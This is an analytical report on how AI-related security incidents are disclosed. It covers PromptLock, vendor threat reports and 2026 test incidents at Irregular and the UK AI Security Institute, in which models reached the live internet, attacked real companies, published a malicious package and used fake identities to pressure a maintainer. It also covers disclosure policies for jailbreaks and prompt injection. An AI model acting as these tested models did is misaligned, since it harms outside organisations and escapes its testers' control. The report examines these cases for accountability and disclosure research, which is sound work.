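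ESET's original post made clear that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET's press release of 27 August included this caveat but used more alarming language, describing "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" and adding that "the threat it represents is very real". The post said that the program's function for destroying data did not appear to exist yet, while the press release said it was "already embedded in the code" but inactive.

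The program turned out to be the work of Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University, who built it to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025). Raz told CyberScoop that they uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*), and ESET found it there without knowing its origin. The one clue in the press release was that the program's instructions included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Bitcoin's inventor, which a criminal would be unlikely to use to collect a ransom.

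On 3 September, ESET added a correction to the top of its post, saying that the NYU researchers had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET reasonably took this to confirm its judgment that the samples were a proof of concept. It also maintained that they were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

That claim is defensible as a statement about software, though wrong about crime, because the program had no criminal author and no victims. The NYU team made a similar claim to have been first. ESET's discovery and the NYU paper concern the same experimental program, so they are not two independent signs of a trend.

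Much of the press coverage left out ESET's caveat. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild", which usually means in real attacks. Raz said that this presentation "really made coverage widespread". Infosecurity Magazine later updated its story to explain that people had at first mistaken the prototype for criminal malware. The university's own account, NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, reports that ESET learned its discovery "was not actual malware" but omits that ESET had already suspected this. The news coverage also led to a public incident database entry, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025).

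PromptLock was a false alarm, but there is other evidence that criminals were using AI. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) points to a threat report that Anthropic published the same month. Anthropic had found a criminal using Claude Code to break into organisations, choose which data to steal and write extortion demands, some for more than $500,000. CyberScoop reports at least 17 targets. This is much better evidence of AI-assisted extortion than PromptLock was, though it rests on Anthropic's account of its own records. It also counts against Beaumont's blunter statement, which Pixel Envy quotes, that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

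### A threat report with a denominator

For its report, Unit 42 collected 405 malicious or experimental files connected with AI from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service. It found that 12 of them, or 3%, had appeared on computers that the company's software protects.

Most of the other 393 files were demonstrations, samples that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Many of the demonstrations attacked only the author's own machine or a private network. Some had ransom addresses from which nobody could recover a payment, much like the one in PromptLock. Anyone who judged the threat by counting files on VirusTotal would have badly overestimated it.

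The 3% is a share of files, so it does not reveal what share of attacks involve AI. A single file, a fake recipe app that carried a hidden backdoor, turned up at more than 50 organisations. The figure is also likely to be too low as a measure of how many of these files reached real victims, for two reasons:

- **Customers.** Unit 42 could see only computers that Palo Alto Networks protects. It writes that about 97% of the samples exist only in test environments and on VirusTotal, but some may have reached other companies' customers.
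- **Dates.** The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, although the report's title refers to August 2026. They end two months before PromptLock surfaced, and any file that first appeared later could not have shown up in them.

Unit 42's reassurance about its own products should be treated more cautiously than its count. Its software raised an alert for all 12 files, and Unit 42 concludes that existing defences catch AI-enabled malware. By the Wilson method used earlier for Cisco's tests, 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 76%. The sample probably also misses the hardest cases, because a file can enter the collection only after someone has noticed it and connected it with AI.

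The low prevalence figure, however, goes against a security vendor's usual interest in alarming customers. In a separate 2026 Unit 42 article, its director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, said market demand for "AI impact" was driving a hype cycle, though he also saw early signs that attackers were adopting AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in February that attackers were increasingly using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. Those uses can leave no trace in the final file, so Unit 42's count could stay low even as they grow.

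### Forrester's defence of vendor research

Episodes like these have made many security professionals suspicious of anything a company publishes about AI attacks. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, argues that the suspicion has gone too far. It mainly defends labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish accounts of how criminals misuse their models.

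Forrester thinks security teams who dismiss the labs' threat reports will miss useful information, because only the labs can see how attackers use their models. Readers have learned from the reports, for instance, that attackers mostly use AI to speed up old methods such as phishing. Forrester also credits the labs with being more open than most security companies, which seldom discuss attacks on themselves. But it admits that the reports are "marketing". Labs want businesses to trust them, and the reports show them catching and stopping attackers.

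Forrester is right that a self-interested report can be informative. But to check it, outsiders need to know where the cases came from, how the publisher established that AI was involved, and how many cases there were in the total they were drawn from. They also need some of the underlying evidence. For malware, this can be just a list of file hashes, digital fingerprints that let other researchers find and study the same files.

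| What outsiders need | Siegel and colleagues | ESET on PromptLock | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the cases | No source named for the attack counts | VirusTotal | VirusTotal, published research, its own analysis service |
| How AI's role was established | Not explained | The program contained written instructions for a named model | Varied; some files only used an AI brand name |
| Denominator | Attacks by ten groups chosen for a link to AI | None, since it describes one case | 405 files |
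| Evidence to examine | Links to other publications | Seven file hashes | Twelve file hashes |

The details in the last two columns helped readers find errors. ESET published enough for the NYU team to recognise its own work, and the correction followed within about a week. Unit 42's hashes exposed a small discrepancy, since the text lists seven variants of FunkSec's ransomware but the hash list includes eight. By contrast, the 80.83% figure circulated for months before MIT Sloan withdrew it.

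Labs' reports are harder to check than malware research because they draw on evidence that only the lab can see, which is also why Forrester finds them valuable. If only Anthropic can see a criminal's conversations with Claude, no one else can confirm what happened in them. Publishing the full conversations could expose victims and teach other criminals. A lab could instead let an outside investigator read them in confidence, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

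Forrester thinks it unfair to hold a lab's report to the same specifications as one from a leading security vendor. That is reasonable for technical formats, but a lab needs no special expertise to say how many similar cases it found and why it chose to publish this one. This information matters because a lab can report only the attacks it noticed, so a set of reports in which it always catches the attacker is poor evidence of how often it catches attackers overall.

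Forrester also urges security chiefs to use the reports as "ammo" to win larger budgets. A documented attack is a good reason for a company to check whether it is vulnerable to the same attack, but the company cannot work out how much to spend on prevention from a handful of attacks that a lab chose to publicise.

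## When the tester caused the incident: Irregular's evaluations in 2026

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations while the security firm Irregular was testing them for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The models were supposed to attack simulated companies, but Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet. Irregular and its clients gave separate accounts of the failure, so readers can compare what each disclosed.

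Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv and raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. Before releasing a model, labs hire the company to test how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. In these exercises, a model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a computer to find a hidden piece of information. The labs had switched off some of the models' safeguards for these tests.

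### How the cases came to light

Anthropic found the problem, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test that did not involve Irregular. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, all in Irregular's environments. On 27 July, it told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks.

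Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta confirmed a case to reporters on 5 August. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, a dated record of such cases, Willison (2026) credits the news site The Information with breaking that story.

Nobody has reported catching any of these attacks as it happened. The earliest known one took place in January and went unnoticed until August.

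### What the first three labs disclosed

Anthropic's account was by far the most detailed. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that had attacked three organisations:

- Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain happened to match the name of a fictional target. They reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
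- One run of Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.
- One run of an unreleased research model broke into a third company, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

OpenAI reported one affected website, whose domain had also matched a fictional target's name. It did not name the model or give the number of runs. Part of its account relied on Irregular's investigation, so the two companies' descriptions are not independent. In a shorter statement, a Meta spokesperson said that a "misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model Muse Spark internet access and that the model had then exploited a flaw at another company.

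The accounts differ on who was responsible. Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, in which its prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but Irregular's environment provided it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The cause matters because a misunderstanding about procedure could affect every test a client commissions, while a slip in one environment might affect only a single test.

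In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had also generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

### Anthropic's correction

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its account. While gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, it had found some that its first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs and moved the date of the earliest known attack from April back to January.

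Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but people could have read only a tiny fraction of the material, so the reliability of the total of four depends on how well the automated search worked.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Its researchers later reran the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 still attacked when the researchers made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic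 concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The revision is more trustworthy than the original because it moved some of the blame from a supplier to Anthropic's own product. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can judge the worst case for themselves.

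### Irregular's post of 14 August

Before publishing anything itself, Irregular declined to tell reporters whether the problem had affected any other clients. Its spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* a week later.

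The post does not give the number of attacks, affected organisations or clients. Irregular writes that models tried to reach the real domain in "a handful of cases" and that the incident involved "a few of our customers". The only frequency it reports is that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations".

Readers can't work out the number of incidents from that rate alone. If Irregular ran 100,000 advanced simulations, there could have been up to nine incidents, and if it ran a million, up to 99. The rate also depends on which simulations are counted. If a faulty scenario ran 500 times and went wrong four times, its failure rate was 1 in 125, no matter how many other simulations Irregular ran without trouble. Anthropic's original figures, six runs in 141,006, come to about 1 in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's claim. But Anthropic did not say how many of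 those runs took place in Irregular's environments, so the rate there may have been higher.

Irregular also argues that the labs' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents", because the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both statements can be true only if Irregular meant the scenario with the matching domain name, which OpenAI's case resembles. If so, its argument does not cover the malicious package or the break-in by the research model, and Irregular's post describes neither.

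Whether several attacks with one cause count as one incident depends on why they are being counted. An engineer repairing the environment may need to know only the cause, but someone checking that every victim was warned needs the number of organisations attacked, and a researcher studying the models needs the number of runs. The *AI agent system developers* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the Opus 4.7 attack as a separate incident.

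### The critics and Irregular's reasons

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes three security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, gave the most detailed criticism and found "a lot of marketing spin". He objected that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. He also noted that Irregular seemed to give three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, an obscure domain that its checks had missed, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain later. Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last.

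Woodward also criticised Irregular's statement that it has no evidence that a "customer's systems" were breached. Irregular's customers are the labs, so the statement is probably true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that nobody's systems were breached, when Anthropic had already reported that Claude reached a real company's database.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Woodward thought Irregular contradicted itself by describing a single issue and then linking internet access to many incidents at several organisations. But the second remark could refer to cases outside Irregular, such as one at the UK AI Security Institute. The Record reports that Irregular did not say whether affected third parties had been notified, but according to the post, they had been.

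Woodward's broadest complaint was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". This is nearly right, since the post gives no dates for the attacks and doesn't name the models or clients involved. Readers could test the claim about a single scenario, but only because Anthropic had published its own account.

Irregular's two main reasons for its approach are that it was waiting for clients to finish their own disclosures and that its audit was still under way. The first is a real constraint, because a total higher than the labs' figures would have let readers work out that another client was involved. But Irregular could have said, without naming anyone, that some affected clients had not yet spoken publicly. It could also have published a count and called it provisional because the audit was unfinished. Anthropic's first count turned out to be too low, but readers could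 still check it and Anthropic could correct it.

Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely but gave no publication date. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had appeared. In the meantime, Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

### Google's three cases

On 18 September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. Google had known since July. According to the Journal, as quoted by Willison, Google did not think the attacks warranted public disclosure, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

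Google's confirmation undermined Irregular's 14 August statement that its post followed "public comments from all relevant customers". Google had made no public comment by then. In September, Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini cases involved the same security issues as the others and that all "relevant labs" had known since late July. On any ordinary reading, Google was therefore a relevant customer in August and the statement was wrong.

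Google stayed silent for about six weeks after Meta's confirmation. Someone comparing the four labs in August would have found a known case at every lab except Google, and might have concluded, without evidence, that Gemini was better behaved or that Google supervised its testers more closely. Google was also reporting selectively, because it based its decision to stay silent on its own judgment of how the attacks had turned out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published the next month, includes notifying affected parties, the government and the public.

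Google's explanation resembles a claim that Anthropic had just withdrawn. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that Gemini had accessed "websites it thought were part of the test". That may be true, but Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to discover that a similar statement about Claude was too strong. Outsiders would need the transcripts to check Google's explanation.

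### The AI Security Institute's report on its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, 19 in total by AISI's count. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

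AISI dates the activity to 25–28 July. It attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. The public report followed a week later.

Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. The rate was therefore 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35, with an interval of about 0.5% to 15%). This suggests that the models differ but doesn't establish it. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs were not independent. Some agents left accounts and instructions on public sites, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

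Like Irregular, AISI argues that its cases "were not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. But AISI also published the number of actions, runs and models, so a reader who disagrees with the grouping can count the incidents differently.

AISI also reported facts that reflect badly on it. It had deliberately left internet access open and never told the agents how they could use it. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to finish within the agent's limits. AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and wrote that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

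The report is still limited because AISI itself investigated the incident and concluded that no real harm resulted, although it planned an outside review by METR. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, but it learned this from AISI, so its agreement adds little. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, has its own records, which could provide better confirmation. The project's maintainers also saw some of the agent's messages, so both they and GitHub could contradict a false account, and AISI controls neither.

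### What outsiders could check

| Source | First public account | Cases reported | Runs affected | Total runs | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, revised 9 September | Four incidents | Seven | 141,006 in the first search | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5; one unnamed |
| OpenAI, on Irregular's tests | 4 August | One website | Not given | Not given | None |
| AISI | 4 August | 19 actions | Ten | 122 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
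| Meta | 5 August | One company | None reported | None reported | Muse Spark |
| Irregular | 14 August | "A handful" | Not given | Not given | None |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | None reported | None reported | Gemini |

Adding up the cases column would not give the number of victims, because one company may appear in several rows. Irregular writes that models from more than one client attacked the same domain. Irregular is best placed to produce a total without duplicates, since only it worked with all four labs.

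Circumstances partly explain the contrast between AISI and Irregular. AISI had 122 runs to review, while Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a single model release. AISI is a public body, whereas Irregular depends on the labs for its income and had to respect their confidentiality. But Irregular could have published the dates of the attacks, the number of times each faulty scenario ran, and a provisional count of the organisations affected without naming a client or a victim.

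Anthropic's account shows that a private company can disclose much more. Anthropic was writing about its own models, so it didn't need a client's permission, though it withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims. Commercial testers could settle the question of permission in advance by agreeing in the contract what each side may publish about an incident.

### One supplier, several labs

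By early August, readers had seen three large labs report that their models had attacked outsiders during tests. The Next Web (2026) recognised on 9 August that this was largely a story about "a single point of failure", although it included the Hugging Face attack, in which Irregular played no part. After Google's confirmation, Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, drew the contrast sharply: four labs separately losing control of their models would be a story about what models can do, while one badly configured environment is a story about managing a supplier. (Constantin dates every case to May, which Anthropic's incidents from January and April contradict.)

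Sharing a testing firm makes it much more likely that several labs will have failures at once. Suppose any testing firm has a 10% chance in a given year of leaving an environment open to the internet. If four labs use four unconnected firms, the chance that all four have an open environment is 0.1 to the fourth power, or 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same firm, and one mistake affects every client, the chance is 10%. Failures at four unconnected firms would strongly suggest that the whole industry was careless, but four failures at one firm are much weaker evidence of that because one mistake can cause them all.

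But the supplier's mistake explains only how the models reached the internet. Their actions after that also depended on the models themselves, which different companies had trained. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company, while Google says that Gemini stopped. These observations come from separate models, but they are not fully independent, because a similar misleading set-up may have pushed all the models in the same direction. They also do not show that Gemini is safer. Anthropic's research model stopped too, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

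AISI's report is more useful on this point because it comes from a different tester. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits both in Irregular's environment, where it had been told there was no internet, and in AISI's, where it was deliberately given internet access. Similar findings from two testers are better evidence about the model than four labs' reports of tests by a single tester. But the two tests were alike in important ways, since both testers ran the model without its cyber safeguards and gave it a hacking task without clear limits on what it could do online.

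The same reasoning applies to the ordinary scores that outside testers produce. Suppose each lab's published score has a random error of its own, with standard deviation σ, and an error from the tester's methods, with standard deviation τ. If k labs use the same tester and its error affects them all equally, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of:

√(τ² + σ²/k)

If each lab uses a different tester, it is:

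√((τ² + σ²)/k)

With σ = 3 points, τ = 4 points and four labs, the first formula gives about 4.3 points and the second gives 2.5. The first stays above 4 points however many labs are added, because every score contains the same tester's error. A claim such as "leading models can now complete 60% of these attacks" is therefore only slightly better supported by four system cards than by one if the same firm produced all four results.

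A shared tester can make comparisons between labs more accurate, because an error that raises both scores equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With the same figures, the error in the difference between two labs' scores has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points if they share a tester and 7.1 if they use different ones. This advantage disappears if the fault affects models unequally. An accidental internet connection could easily have unequal effects, since one model might find useful information online while another wastes hours attacking the wrong company.

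## How penetration testing handles disclosure, and how AI testing differs

Penetration testers keep most of their reports confidential, as AI testers do. Computer security's reputation for openness comes from a separate practice, coordinated disclosure, which applies to flaws in widely used products.

Suppose the bank's testers find two flaws. The bank has left a default password on its customer database, and the software library that encrypts its connections accepts forged security certificates. Only the bank can change the password, so the testers put that flaw in their confidential report. The library flaw puts every organisation that uses the library at risk, and only the library's maintainers can repair it. The testers should therefore tell the maintainers, normally with the bank's permission and without naming the bank.

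### How a product flaw becomes public

Coordinated disclosure usually has four steps:

1. The finder sends the product's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The finder sets a deadline or agrees on one with the maker. Ninety days is common.
3. The maker confirms the flaw, repairs it and releases a new version.
4. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the maker or the finder publishes the details.

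Two voluntary international standards cover how software makers handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing the flaws. Neither sets a single deadline, so those who find flaws write their own policies. Anthropic, for example, uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Anthropic gives software makers 90 days, with possible 14-day extensions, and waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details.

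For example, this process produced CVE-2026-5194, the identifier for a critical flaw that Anthropic (2026) reported in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The flaw allowed an attacker to forge certificates for any server. With a shared identifier, a bank's security scanner and the library's release notes can refer to the same flaw without ambiguity. However, the CVE list is incomplete because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory.

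### Why penetration-test reports stay private

In a penetration test, the contract determines who may read the report. Special Publication 800-115, a guide to security testing from the US standards agency NIST, advises the two sides to agree on written rules before the test, including how the testers will handle data. The client receives the report, and there is no deadline for publication. The client may show a summary to a regulator or a large customer. Only a few organisations, mostly open-source projects and makers of privacy software, publish whole reports.

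This secrecy is reasonable because the report explains how to break in, and some flaws take months to fix. But it also means customers may never learn how badly their bank did on the test.

A vendor that keeps its report on a bank's chatbot private is following normal practice. Confidentiality is much harder to defend when the testers find a jailbreak that works on the underlying model, because thousands of other products may use that model. The contract should therefore allow the testers to tell the model's developer.

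### Public lessons from confidential tests

Two government programmes show how confidential tests can still inform the public. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers free tests to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. On request, a CISA team spends a week attacking an organisation's network from outside and a week from inside. The team delivers its report within ten days, according to CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022). Without written agreement, CISA does not share information that would identify the organisation.

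CISA also publishes a summary of each year's tests. The number of tests rose from 112 in the 2021 fiscal year (CISA, 2022) to 121 in 2022 (CISA, 2023) and 143 in 2023, when the US Coast Guard carried out some of them. For 2023, CISA (2024) combined weaknesses from many organisations into one sample attack, from the first break-in to the theft of data, and added real attacks by Chinese state groups for comparison. The sample attack shows readers how such a break-in works without identifying the organisations tested.

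The summary also reports that testers most often got in through valid accounts, for example by using a default password or a former employee's account. This technique accounts for 41% of successful attempts. The accompanying charts, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), label the figure a "success rate", but that must be wrong because the percentages for all the ways of getting in add up to 100%.

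Each of those percentages also matches a whole number out of 327, which suggests that the testers got in 327 times, 135 of them through valid accounts. Those 135 successes could have come from 135 organisations or far fewer, and CISA's charts leave out failed attempts. The Coast Guard reports a better figure for judging how common a weakness is. Its testers cracked scrambled passwords to reach the most powerful accounts in 89% of their assessments.

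CISA warns readers in *Cyber Assessments* not to treat the results as "a rigorous statistical representation" of American organisations, and gives the small sample as the reason in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*. Organisations also have to ask for a test, so the data probably leaves out those that never think about security.

The Bank of England and two other British regulators run a similar programme, CBEST, for banks, insurers and other important financial firms. Testers imitate plausible attackers, such as a hostile state or a corrupt employee, and attack the firm's live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests and groups the weaknesses into five areas, from network security to staff training. It reports 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. The regulators name no firm and do not say how many of the 13 tests found each weakness, so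 a reader cannot tell whether weak passwords, for example, turned up in two tests or twelve.

The regulators have become more open. In 2022 they published only a covering letter and put the findings in an appendix "which is not published" (Bank of England, *2022 CBEST thematic findings*, 2022). The 2023 report was the first to appear in full, according to Radmore's *Regulators publish 2023 cyber findings* (2023). The 2025 report was the first to describe commonly used techniques in the standard vocabulary that CISA also uses.

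AI testing has only partial equivalents. The UK AI Security Institute has published some pooled results, but it mainly tests models, whereas CISA and the Bank test whole organisations. The combined statistics from Cobalt, CyberCX and BreachLock cover clients' AI products, but the public accounts of them omit the number of AI tests. A financial regulator could copy CBEST fairly directly by having testers attack the chatbots and agents of a dozen banks, then publishing how many tests were run and how many banks had each kind of flaw. With so few banks, it would have to leave out identifying details, as CBEST does.

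### What AI companies count as a flaw

Coordinated disclosure also depends on the maker accepting the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI. They took the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched company websites and the main bounty platforms for policies.

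The study found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% of the sample offered rewards for reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Just 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws, though the share was 48% among model developers.

The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or rejected some common kinds of AI flaw.

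| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Stealing a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of AI flaws that break a traditional security rule, such as the rule that one customer can't see another's data, but they disagree about whether to accept reports of harmful answers. According to Piao and colleagues, one of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That reason is sensible if a customer tricks a bank's chatbot into telling a rude joke, but much less convincing if the answer helps the user harm someone else, which ordinary security rules were not written to cover.

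These figures describe written policies, which may differ from practice. For example, the coding tool Cursor had no policy on AI flaws but still fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. Piao and colleagues could not see the scope of private bounty programmes or the companies' internal testing. Their data end in August 2025, and seven companies had addressed AI flaws for the first time that year, so the 18% is probably out of date.

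### Why AI flaws fit the process badly

Some of the companies' objections reflect real differences between AI systems and ordinary software. Five companies rejected reports that they could not reliably reproduce. The randomness that complicates retests can also lead an engineer to close a valid report after trying the attack a few times without success. A useful report therefore has to state how many times the finder tried the attack and how often it worked.

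There may also be no patch to install. OpenAI excludes some problems with its models because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Google thinks that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. A lab can retrain the model or add a filter, but neither guarantees that a reworded attack will fail. This weakens the disclosure deadline, which works by pressing the maker to finish a repair. If no repair exists after 90 days, the finder must either publish a working attack against a system that nobody can fully defend or keep quiet about a danger users might want to know about. Anthropic has nonetheless extended its bounty programme to its safeguards because it thinks attacks can help improve them.

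It can also be unclear whom to tell. The bank's chatbot may combine the bank's own instructions, a software company's product and a lab's model, and the finder may not know which of them caused the failure. The same jailbreak may also work on models from several labs. Reporting it to only one lab leaves the others unaware, while posting it publicly alerts attackers as well as the labs.

Shared technology does not always create this problem. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The flaws were in separate programs, including one from Amazon Web Services, so Alt Security could approach each maker in the usual way. Despite the headline, the firm did not report a breach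 of Anthropic's own systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws it had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still awaiting fixes.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Shayne Longpre, then a PhD student at MIT, worked with experts from universities, security, the AI industry and civil society on a system for reporting AI flaws. According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), outsiders who found a flaw usually told nobody, emailed one company, or posted the flaw on social media before someone else could claim it.

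The group proposed a standard form for reporting everything an engineer needs to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. A central body would then pass the report to everyone who could help. For a universal jailbreak, that might include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If someone had tampered with training data, the central body might also tell the data's suppliers and the makers of products built on the model.

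The third proposal is a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who look for flaws responsibly. Researchers who try to make a chatbot misbehave may be breaking its terms of use, which gives them a reason not to report what they find. Longpre said in April 2025 that safe harbours existed for traditional security flaws but not for other AI flaws. Piao and colleagues later found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the rest. But that 67% is only about 32 companies, and a general safe harbour may not protect a researcher who provokes harmful output if the same policy excludes that kind of output.

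Ordinary software already has organizations that coordinate vulnerability reports among many vendors, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988. A similar organization for AI would settle whom to tell, and a report form that recorded failed attempts would help with attacks that work only some of the time, but neither would produce a patch. A central store of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves, and each additional recipient would make a leak more likely. The case for sharing is strongest when several labs can each act on the report before it becomes public.

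### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

A public record of disclosures lets outsiders check a company's claims in some detail. Anthropic's ledger is a good example, although it covers flaws that AI found in ordinary open-source software, not flaws in AI systems. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself, and has tracked these in the public ledger since May.

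| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic has not yet reported some other findings that reviewers have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity to report them all.

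The ledger has 7,349 entries, one for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. To avoid helping attackers, Anthropic starts each entry with only a date and a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from a full description of the flaw. Changing even one character of the description would produce a different hash. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainer, and the project's name and the type of flaw once the disclosure window has closed. Anyone can then recalculate the hash from the published description to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description.

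This makes it hard to drop an embarrassing finding quietly. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), hashes stay in the ledger even when the company withdraws a finding. The page also explains that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. But a hash cannot show that the flaw is real, and the other 30,617 candidates have no entry, so the ledger provides no check on them.

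### VulnCheck's recount

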